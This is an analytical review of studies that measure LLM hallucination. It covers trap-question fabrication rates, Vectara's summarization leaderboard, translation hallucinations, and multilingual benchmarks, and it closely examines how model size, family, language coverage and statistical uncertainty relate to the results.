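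Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require a count, sum or comparison across several. The rest are trap questions, which ask about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents or about a detail that one document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model answers instead of saying that the information is missing.

The study lists the models as having 1 to 480 billion parameters, although the two DeepSeek models have 671 billion. Each model completed eight runs at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). The table shows some of the results for documents totalling about 32,000 tokens.

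| Model | Total parameters | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 355 billion | 1.19% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 106 billion | 3.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 39.98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 49.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 26.51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 26.49% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 6.35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 57.44% |
| Qwen3 4B, July 2025 version | 4 billion | 25.30% |

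The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions, and only seven of the 35 stayed below 10%.

Roig describes the rates of the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models as comparable, but they are 13 points apart. Whether that gap could be chance depends on the number of questions. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/1,008, which would fit 126 trap questions asked eight times each. Repeating questions does not enlarge the sample, so each rate is uncertain by up to about nine points. The 405-billion-parameter model is probably better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model's apparent disadvantage to the 8-billion-parameter one could be chance at this length, but with 128,000 tokens of documents their rates were 57% and 32%, a wider gap that is too large to be chance.

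The rates in the table are also the lowest that each model achieved at any temperature on any hardware. This favors models that ran on more machines, because they had more chances of a lucky result. Qwen3 235B had rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same type of chip, so picking the best result can lower a rate by a point or two. The gap was larger for DeepSeek V3.1, which had a rate of 14.38% on one type of chip and 6.35% on another. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused this gap. These effects are too small to explain the difference between 3% and 50%.

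Temperature had little effect. The study reports that a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication. But three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have been best about 75% of the time. Zero was therefore the best setting more often than chance would predict.

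### What "family matters more than size" means

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does, but reports no statistical test. As a rough test, the table below gives the share of the variance in the published fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens that each factor accounts for. Size is the logarithm of total parameters, and family is the developer's name.

| | All 35 models | Llama and Qwen only (24 models) |
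|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 42% | 22% |
| Family alone | 64% | 24% |
| Both together | 73% | 49% |

Across all 35 models, family accounts for more of the variance than size does. Part of this lead is an artefact, because sorting the models into six groups at random would account for about 15% of the variance, while a random number in place of size would account for about 3%. When this is corrected for, family still accounts for 58% and size for 40%.

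However, family and size are correlated. All eight GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models have more than 100 billion parameters, and none of the three Granite models has more than about 32 billion. When a family contains only large models, its low rate could be due to size, training or both, but the calculation for family alone attributes all of it to family. Llama and Qwen are the only families in the study that range from a few billion parameters to several hundred billion, and among their models, family and size account for differences in the rate about equally well.

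Larger models also tended to fabricate less than smaller ones from the same developer. Ten times as many parameters went with a fabrication rate about 9 points lower on average (95% interval about 3 to 15 points). The interval is probably too narrow, because models from one developer share data and methods and so are not independent. If we ignore the developer, the difference is about 15 points, so roughly two fifths of the apparent benefit of size comes from which developers make the large models.

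A developer can change the training data, post-training and design from one release to the next, so "family" is not a cause in itself either. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 belong to the same family and have the same size and architecture, but their rates differ by 20 points. The two versions of Qwen3 4B differ by 32 points. These pairs are better evidence that training matters than the comparison between families, because neither size nor developer can explain the differences.

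### Finding a fact and admitting that one is missing

When asked about facts that the documents did contain, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90%. On the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 50% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick found 97% of the facts but fabricated answers to 28% of the trap questions.

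How much this matters depends on how often users ask about something the documents don't cover. If 100 of 1,000 questions had no answer in the text, then at these rates GLM 4.5 Air would fail on about 80 of the 1,000 and Llama 3.1 70B on about 138. If half the questions had no answer, the failures would be about 60 and 297, but a test with only answerable questions would score the two models about the same.

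Roig is right that the two abilities are distinct, but wrong to call them weakly correlated. Across the 35 models, the published scores for finding facts and for fabrication have a correlation of −0.69, mainly because the weakest models were bad at both. The correlation does not hold among capable models. The 21 models that found at least 88% of the facts fabricated answers to between 2% and 53% of the trap questions. So a model may need some reading ability to detect that a fact is missing, but beyond that point its post-training probably determines whether it reports this.

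### Longer documents

Most models fabricated more when they were given more text. The next table covers seven of the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths, again with each model's best setting.

| Model | Total parameters | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 80 billion | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen3 4B, July 2025 version | 4 billion | 25% | 30% | 26% |
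| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 480 billion | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| GLM 4.7 | about 355 billion | 16% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 44% | 52% | 52% |
| GLM 4.6 | about 355 billion | 7% | 14% | 70% |

GLM 4.6 tied with Qwen3 Next for hallucination rate on trap questions at the shortest document length, but had the highest rate of any model at the longest. Its score for finding facts also fell, from 95% to 58%, but much less than its performance on trap questions. A buyer who tested it only on short documents would not have seen either decline.

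Larger size did little to protect models from the effects of longer inputs. At 200,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fabricated less than the 235-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model answered only 52% of all questions correctly, compared with 70% for the larger one, and between 8% and 13% of its replies ran on until they hit the output limit, which may have kept its fabrication rate down. Similarly, at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell by 8 points while its overall accuracy fell by 10.

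### Hybrid attention in Qwen3 Next

Qwen3 Next had the best result at 200,000 tokens, with a rate of 10.25%, and its design, called hybrid attention, differs from that of most other models in the study. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Reading 200,000 tokens takes about 39 times as many comparisons as reading 32,000. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3 Next instead use a method called Gated DeltaNet. Each of these layers keeps a running summary in a fixed-size set of numbers and updates it with every token, so the computation per token does not rise as the text gets longer. The remaining quarter use ordinary attention and can still access any earlier token directly.

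Nobody has tested whether the hybrid design explains Qwen3 Next's steadiness. The model also differs from the other Qwen3 models in its training data, post-training and total size. It isn't obvious why a fixed-size summary would help a model notice that a name is absent from a long text, since the summary has to discard detail to stay the same size. The three Granite 4.0 H models in the study are also hybrids, though they use a different kind of summary layer. Their fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens were 43%, 53% and 78%, all among the eight highest. When the documents grew to 128,000 tokens, two of those rates fell and one rose.

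Roig also suggests that mixture-of-experts routing may help models cope with long documents, because the overall accuracy of both Qwen3 Next and Qwen3 30B-A3B declined gently. But ten of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens, including GLM 4.6, are mixtures of experts. Separating the two features would take a controlled comparison like the one Cheng and colleagues made for Engram.

Qwen3 Next was also compared with a weaker set of models at this length. The 11 models did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, because those five did not support documents of this length. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 and MiniMax M2 both had lower rates than Qwen3 Next.

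### Template documents and a company author

Templates make the scoring reliable, but they also make the documents unusually regular. If every contract lists the same details in the same order, a missing detail may be easier to spot than in ordinary writing, but a hundred nearly identical contracts may be easier to mix up. The absolute rates may therefore not hold for a company's own files. The large differences between models are more likely to hold, although the study covers only English and no one has repeated it with a different method.

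Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and the testing company Signal65 supplied most of the computing hardware. The two companies later promoted the benchmark together in Signal65's *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026). Both benefit if businesses worry about hallucination, but neither has an evident interest in whether GLM beats Llama. The tables are a more practical concern. A language model produced them from the raw data and people then reviewed them, but GLM 4.5's rate at its most accurate setting is 1.88% in one table and 1.29% in another. Errors of that size would not affect the main comparisons.

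### The 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4

Claims that small models can be just as faithful to a document as large ones often go back to a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents. The original version of the *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) had models summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories. A detection model classified each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The hallucination rate was the share of summaries classified as inconsistent, counting only the 831 documents that no model refused to summarize.

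In 2024, Intel's Neural Chat 7B had a rate of 2.8% on this test. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* compares this with 3% for GPT-4, which outsiders have estimated to have 1.8 trillion parameters. The difference is about two summaries in a thousand, so the two models were roughly level. By April 2025, with a newer version of the detector, Neural Chat's latest version had a rate of 2.6%, compared with 1.8% for GPT-4.

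Yet on the same leaderboard, larger models hallucinated less on average. In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, Nielsen plotted the hallucination rates of 62 models against their estimated sizes and found that the rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Both findings can be true because a trend line describes an average, and individual models lie far from it. In Vectara's table of April 2025, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had hallucination rates ranging from 1.3% for GLM-4-9B to 29.9% for Falcon 7B. By Nielsen's slope, going from 7 billion parameters to 1.8 trillion would lower the rate by only about 7 percentage points, a difference that a well-trained small model can easily make up.

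The trend is also uneven. The next table gives rates from the same leaderboard for three families, as shares of all summaries.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 billion | 25.2% | 3.7% | – |
| 1–1.7 billion | 15.8% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 3–4 billion | 7.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 7–8 billion | 2.8% | 3.0% | – |
| 12–14 billion | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 27–32 billion | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
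| 72 billion | 4.3% | – | – |

In Qwen2.5, the rate fell steeply up to 7 billion parameters and then stopped falling. The later Qwen3 family showed hardly any trend. With 831 documents, differences of a point or so could be chance, so size has no clear effect above about 7 billion parameters in these families. Llama 3.1 improved slightly, from 5.4% at 8 billion parameters to 3.9% at 405 billion, but this too could be chance. A straight line through all the models averages the steep part with the flat part. Nielsen extended the line to predict zero hallucinations at about 10 trillion parameters but doubted that models would really get there, and the flat part of the table supports that doubt. Nielsen also found that rates fell by 3 points a year. Since newer models were often larger, the plots cannot separate the effect of size from that of better training.

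Among all but the smallest models, training affected hallucination rates more than size did. Intel built Neural Chat from Mistral 7B and post-trained it on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Mistral's own Instruct v0.3, also built on Mistral 7B, had a rate of 9.5%. Neural Chat's lower rate may be partly due to length, since its summaries averaged 61 words and Instruct's averaged 98. Pruned models may also have gained by writing less. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same number of parameters, but V3 had a rate of 3.9% and R1, which DeepSeek trained further to reason before answering, had a rate of 14.3%. Length does not explain this gap, since R1's summaries were slightly shorter.

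### Vectara's current leaderboard

By 2025, the best models had hallucination rates near 1% on the original test, too close to rank. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 unpublished articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are deliberately complex, such as an extract from a signal processor manual. The model is instructed to use only the passage and to keep the summary to at most a fifth of the passage's length. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize.

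Hallucination rates were much higher on the new test. When the test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Google's results are another case of a developer's larger model doing worse than its smaller one, but Google has not published the size of either model, and they differ in more than size.

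Scoring each summary as a whole also penalizes models whose summaries contain more claims. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has about a 14% chance. The new articles allow longer summaries, which may explain some of the rise in rates and some of the differences between models.

Vectara uses its own detector for the leaderboard and sells access to it, along with a tool for correcting hallucinations. A harder test makes both products look more necessary. The detector's mistakes also count as the models' mistakes, and outsiders can't check its results because they can't see the articles. Intel had an interest in the earlier result as well, because it had trained Neural Chat on its own chips, and it published a testimonial from Vectara praising the model. The rates could still be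 accurate, but a gap of a percentage point or two is not a sound basis for choosing between models.

Results on one document task also do not carry over well to another. Vectara lists IBM's Granite 4 among the models close behind the leader at launch, while the three Granite 4.0 models in Roig's study fabricated answers to between 43% and 78% of the trap questions. Vectara and Roig may have tested different versions, but the tasks also differ. A model writing a summary always has something in the text to report, whereas a model answering a trap question correctly has to notice that the text does not contain the answer.

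## Eleven models compared in thirty languages

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) studied translation, another task in which a model works from a supplied text. It found that a model with 330 million parameters hallucinated far less than the 12-billion-parameter model it had learned from, at least in languages with little training text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 11 open-weight chat models in 30 languages and found that the smaller models hallucinated more on average. So did models whose developers listed more supported languages, but that finding is based on about five data points.

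### A translation model that hallucinated less than its teacher

M2M-100 is a family of three models that translate directly between 100 languages. All three were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. SMaLL-100 is an even smaller model distilled from the largest of the three. Its training data included only 100,000 sentence pairs for each translation direction, regardless of how much text was available in the languages.

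Guerreiro and colleagues had the models translate Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. They counted a translation as a hallucination if the model largely ignored the source sentence or repeated the same phrase over and over. The table gives the share of translations that were hallucinations, averaged over language pairs.

| Model | Parameters | Little training text | Moderate amount | Plenty |
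|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

On pairs with little training text, SMaLL-100 hallucinated on average about a fifth as often as its teacher. A few pairs with very high rates inflate the averages, but SMaLL-100's median was also lower (0.57% against 2.19%). On pairs with a moderate amount of text, the teacher hallucinated slightly less, by about two translations in 10,000. SMaLL-100 hallucinated less on these pairs only when neither language was English or when the researchers had added errors such as misspellings to the source.

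The most likely explanation is that SMaLL-100 was trained on a more even sample of languages, which stopped the common ones from dominating. But the part of SMaLL-100 that writes the translation also has 3 layers instead of 12, which may make it depend more on what the rest of the model has extracted from the source. No model in the study had only one of these changes, so their effects can't be separated. Hallucinating less did not necessarily make SMaLL-100 a better translator. For language pairs with little text, Guerreiro and colleagues found that higher hallucination rates correlated strongly with lower translation quality in the M2M models (−0.80 to −0.85) but only weakly in SMaLL-100 (−0.39).

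Among the M2M models, the effect of size depended on the direction of translation. As size increased, the average hallucination rate fell from 6.2% to 4.1% and then 3.2% for translations out of English, but rose from 1.8% to 2.3% and then 2.5% for translations into English. Increasing size also did not reliably remove errors that came from the training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and the researchers found sentences in the training data that matched toxic hallucinations exactly. SMaLL-100 had learned some of the same sentences from its teacher model.

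General-purpose language models make different mistakes when they translate. ChatGPT sometimes answered in the wrong language, added material, or replied that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) therefore also counts refusals and wrong-language output as hallucinations, so rates based on its definition cannot be compared with those in the table. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), the text these models invent may be only partly unrelated to the source, which makes it harder to detect. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes automatically collecting a model's own hallucinated translations and training the model to avoid them.

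### Counting hallucinated tokens in thirty languages

Ul Islam and colleagues tested eleven models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters from six families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, EuroLLM, Aya 23 and Mistral. They used GPT-4 to write 51,133 questions from 25,685 Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, none of them English. The models answered at length and from memory.

There were too many answers to check by hand, so the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to mark the wrong tokens. They trained it on about 30,000 English passages containing deliberate errors, which they machine-translated into every language in the study. The detector reads a Wikipedia reference text alongside each answer.

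A detector misses some hallucinations and flags some correct text. To allow for this, ul Islam and colleagues measured its precision and recall in each language and calculated

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and the detector flags 900 as hallucinated. If the detector's precision is 80%, 720 of those tokens are hallucinated. If its recall is 60%, those 720 are 60% of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 720 ÷ 0.6 = 1,200 and the hallucination rate is 12% of tokens.

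The correction works only if the detector performs the same on real answers as it did in testing. For most languages, the test passages contained errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose, often several in a few sentences. Errors are probably rarer in real answers, which would lower the detector's precision. For example, a detector that flags 85% of hallucinated tokens and 5% of correct ones has a precision of 92% on test passages where 40% of tokens are hallucinated. Using that precision for answers where 10% of tokens are hallucinated, the formula gives an estimated hallucination rate of 14%. The published rates may therefore be too high, although the ranking of models would still be right if the detector worked equally well on all of them.

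For five of the languages, ul Islam and colleagues also had people mark the errors. Rates based on the human labels correlated at 0.83 with rates based on GPT-4's, which the researchers took as support for using GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages. But both sets of rates start from the same count of flagged tokens and differ only in the correction, so they would be correlated even if one correction were poor. In German, using the human labels lowers the estimated rate by about a quarter.

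The study also uses a broad definition of hallucination, which includes opinions and statements that the reference text neither confirms nor contradicts. The reference text was only the opening section of the Wikipedia article, so a model could be marked down for adding a true detail from elsewhere. If larger models add more such details, the study would understate their advantage.

### Four families with two sizes

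Average rates ranged from about 7% to 12%. The two Gemma models had the lowest average rates, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the highest. The study grouped the models into small (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) and large (7 to 9 billion), and four families had models in both groups.

| Family | Which size hallucinated more |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Small, significantly |
| Qwen2.5 | Small, significantly |
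| EuroLLM | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | Large, significantly |
| All models together | Small (p = 0.01) |

The significance tests make this evidence look stronger than it is. Each model had 15 estimates because three versions of the detector each checked five batches of its answers. Those estimates measure how much one model's score varies between batches and detectors, so they can establish that the two Qwen models really differ. They don't measure how much small models differ from one another, which we need to know before generalizing from these models to small models as a class.

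For judging the effect of size, the sample is closer to four model families than to 15 estimates per model, and the four families disagree. Even if the smaller model had done worse in all four, the evidence would be weak, because four families would all point the same way one time in eight by chance alone. The overall comparison also includes Aya and Mistral, which had models only in the large group, so it partly reflects differences between developers. The result is consistent with larger models hallucinating less, but it covers only about a fivefold range of sizes and could easily change with a few more families.

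### The correlation with declared languages

Models that officially supported more languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. We can work out how many data points lie behind this, because the p-value for a given correlation depends on the number of points, n, through

t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

A correlation of r = 0.88 across five data points gives t = 3.2 and p = 0.049, which matches the published p-value. Six points would give a p-value of about 0.02, and 11 would give one below 0.001. The correlation therefore appears to have been calculated across about five model families rather than the 11 individual models.

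With five points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.99. If we removed one family, the other four would need a correlation above 0.95 to be significant. The researchers also looked at several other predictors, including answer length and the amount of text online, which makes it more likely that a p-value would fall just below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

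The number of declared languages is also a poor measure of what a model learned from. Gemma 2 officially supports only English, yet it had the lowest average rates across the 30 languages tested, which did not include English. It must have learned a good deal from text in languages its developer does not list. Conversely, a developer might list a language after training on only a little text in it. The model families differ in developer, training text and post-training too, and any of these differences could explain why Gemma did better than EuroLLM, which declares 35 languages.

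ul Islam and colleagues also found that the gap between small and large models widened as the number of supported languages grew (p < 0.001). We would expect this if small models lacked the capacity for many languages. But EuroLLM should then have had one of the widest gaps, and its two models did not differ significantly. The analysis also treats repeated estimates of the same few models as data points, so its p-value has the same weakness as the others. The larger models' advantage was also greater in longer answers.

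### Hebrew, Sindhi and the amount of text online

In this study, a language's hallucination rate was unrelated to its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, or to the size of its Wikipedia, so models did not hallucinate most in the languages they had seen least. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in languages they knew better, which raised the number of hallucinated tokens but not their share.

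Much of the gap between Hebrew and Sindhi comes from the correction. The detector's recall in Hebrew was only 33%, so the formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. These factors imply that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi. If its recall in Hebrew had been 76%, the average for all languages, the estimated rate would have been about 7%. The correction may be right, since a detector that misses two thirds of errors needs a large correction. But a mistake in it would change the estimate a lot, and such mistakes across 30 languages could hide a real link between hallucination rates and the amount of text online.

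The questions also differed between languages because they came from each language's own Wikipedia. A small Wikipedia may cover mainly well-known subjects, and questions about those are easier to answer.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) by translating one set of short factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One question was about the county seat of Irion County, Texas, which is Mertzon. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly in English and German but named three other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The model had evidently stored the fact but did not retrieve it in those three languages.

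Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu was about half to two thirds lower than in English. The study counts every reply without the reference answer as a hallucination, including those with unusual spellings of translated names. This probably exaggerates the drop a little, but not enough to explain such a large one.

Larger models were more accurate in every language, but a gap between languages remained. Across the three sets of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered an average of 74% correctly in English and about 33% in Urdu. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 86% in English and about 42% in Urdu. The larger model was much less accurate in Urdu than the smaller one was in English.

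The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A model asked for a particular name has either learned it or not, but a model writing a long answer can stick to facts it has learned or write less. For users who need specific facts, Datta and colleagues' results are the better guide. They suggest that the language of the question can matter more than a ninefold difference in model size.

### Do languages compete for space?

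The idea that supporting more languages might cause hallucination comes from a known training problem called the curse of multilinguality. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each language uses some of them for its vocabulary, its grammar and facts found only in texts in that language. Adding languages therefore leaves less room for the others. But learning one language can also help with another, because a model that has learned Spanish already has much of what it needs for Portuguese.

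Experiments that vary the languages directly measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, instead of hallucination. The largest is Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

loss = floor + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in the language being tested. The other letters are constants. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that more languages increase the loss that comes from limited size. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help. By this formula, a developer who goes from 10 languages to 40 without any loss of quality needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. The competition is real but fairly mild.

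Storage seems to matter more than computation. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models with 64 combinations of size, number of experts and number of languages. They measured loss on 12 languages in models trained on only those 12 and in models trained on 200, keeping the amount of text in each of the 12 the same. The extra languages raised the loss by 0.080 in dense models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts, although both used about the same number of active parameters. This fits the evidence that a model's total parameters largely determine how many facts it can store.

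The average can also hide which languages get worse. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, they used enough extra computation to restore the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of those 50 still did worse than before.

The number of languages may matter less than how much text each one gets. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on between 25 and 400 languages, always with 40% of the text in English. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got a larger share, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss on some other languages rose by up to 0.1.

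That difference helps reconcile the results. In natural proportions, most of the added languages are so rare that they take up almost none of the training. Dag and colleagues flattened the proportions, so that a language with 100 times as much text as another appeared only about four times as often. This gave rare languages a larger share of the training. Their models were also smaller, so they had less capacity to divide among the languages.

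Foroutan and colleagues also varied the share of English from 0% to 100% in the training data of models covering 30 languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the models began to do worse in the other languages once English passed about 40%. When the researchers instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, even a 60% share of English did little harm, which suggests that the earlier decline came mainly from having less text in the other languages.

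These experiments make it plausible that a small model covering many languages would know less in each, but they do not show that it would hallucinate more. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens depend on grammar and common phrases rather than rare facts. Loss also does not reliably predict test scores. In Dag and colleagues' models, extra experts reduced the loss penalty for adding languages, but on two tests of choosing a sensible continuation, the extra experts helped less with 200 languages than with 12. An experiment on hallucination would have to vary the languages in the training text, keep the post-training the same, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

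### Facts that stay in one language

The effect of extra languages on how many facts a model learns depends partly on whether it can learn a fact in one language and use it in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text. They continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 chosen facts. If the model could still pick the right answer in Persian, it had probably carried the fact over from English.

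Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over. Facts about Persian culture, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred. The results also depended on how hard the wrong options were to rule out. When these were random answers to other questions, the model scored far higher, because it could match a Persian name to an Iranian city without having learned the fact. That shortcut helped little when the wrong options were other Iranian cities.

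The experiment covers one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts, so larger models or closer languages might share more. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that how often a fact appeared in the training text largely explained whether a model recalled it correctly across languages.

If facts do not transfer between languages, supporting more languages takes up a lot of a model's capacity. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a model with room for 40 million invented biographies in one language could hold only about 1.3 million if it had to store each one separately in 30 languages. A model that shared every fact between languages would store each biography only once and need extra space just for the languages themselves. Real models fall between these extremes, and how much they share may affect hallucination more than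 how many languages they officially support.

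## Five models in four languages, and what a small sample can show

When a model has learned few facts in a user's language, the user can supply them in a document, but the model still has to interpret it correctly. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open-weight models on Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, hallucinated far more than the others in every language. Among the four with 12 billion or more, the two largest hallucinated less in Danish and Icelandic, but not consistently in English or German. Each model answered 1,000 questions per language, which is enough to detect differences between many of these models, but five models are far too few to measure the effect of size.

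### Short answers from Wikipedia articles

The questions come from *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025), an earlier dataset in 306 languages. Smart had Gemini 1.5 Pro write questions about Wikipedia articles, with answers that were as short as possible and appeared word for word in the text. Gemini then rephrased each question so that a model could not find the answer just by matching words. Every question has an answer in its article, so the test, unlike Roig's trap questions, doesn't measure whether a model admits that information is missing.

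Thoresen and Smart trained a separate classifier for each language to detect hallucinations. GPT-5-mini rewrote correct answers into false but plausible ones by changing facts, dates or numbers, and marked the parts it had changed. Each classifier learned from 4,000 correct and 4,000 altered answers to label each token as supported or unsupported by the article. The table gives the share of all answers in which the classifier flagged at least one token as unsupported.

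| Model | Parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Counting tokens instead of answers changes some of the rankings. In Icelandic, the classifier flagged far more of Qwen3-14B's answers than of the 32-billion-parameter Cogito model's, but it flagged 17% of Qwen3-14B's tokens and 18% of Cogito's.

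Because the order of the models varies, Thoresen and Smart suggest that architecture, training data and language coverage "may matter as much as raw parameter count". They add that firm conclusions would need a larger sample, which could mean more questions or more models. More questions would give a more precise rate for each of these five models, while more models would show whether size predicts the rate in general.

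### What 1,000 questions can settle

In German, Qwen3-14B had a rate of 4% and the 32-billion-parameter Cogito model 6%. The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary if the researchers drew new questions. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n questions, it is

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

For the German gap, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.01. The gap of 0.02 is about two standard errors, and a gap that large would happen by chance roughly one time in 25 if the models were equally good. But the published rates are rounded. If the unrounded rates were 4.5% and 5.5%, the gap would be only about one standard error, which is weak evidence of any difference.

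With five models, the study also allows ten comparisons in each language, or 40 in all, so we would expect about two gaps of this size even if all the models were equally good. Someone who looks through the table for a smaller model that beat a larger one is likely to find one by luck.

On the other hand, the formula treats the two models' answers as independent, although both models answered the same questions. If they tended to fail on the same ones, the gap would be more reliable than it appears. Suppose Cogito's answers were also flagged on 30 of the 40 questions where Qwen3-14B's were. The models would then differ on only 40 questions, 10 where only Qwen3-14B's answer was flagged and 30 where only Cogito's was, and the gap would be about three standard errors. The published rates don't include this overlap.

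The Icelandic rates of the two Cogito models, 18% and 19%, differ by less than their standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the test can't show which is better. But both are about four standard errors better than Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The clearest case of a smaller model doing better is in English, where the 32-billion-parameter Cogito model had a rate of 1% and the 70-billion-parameter one 3%. That gap is about three standard errors, but the rates are rounded, and the unrounded gap could be as small as about one and a half.

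### When a model makes no errors at all

The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. A model with an error rate of p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of making no errors in n independent trials. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after a perfect score we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. That limit is 0.3% for 1,000 questions and 10% for 30.

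Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had 17 practitioners in this field review answers by eleven models. Some answers included citations, and some models invented up to 40% of the citations they gave. The reviewers found no invented citations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Nova Premier or GPT-4.1.

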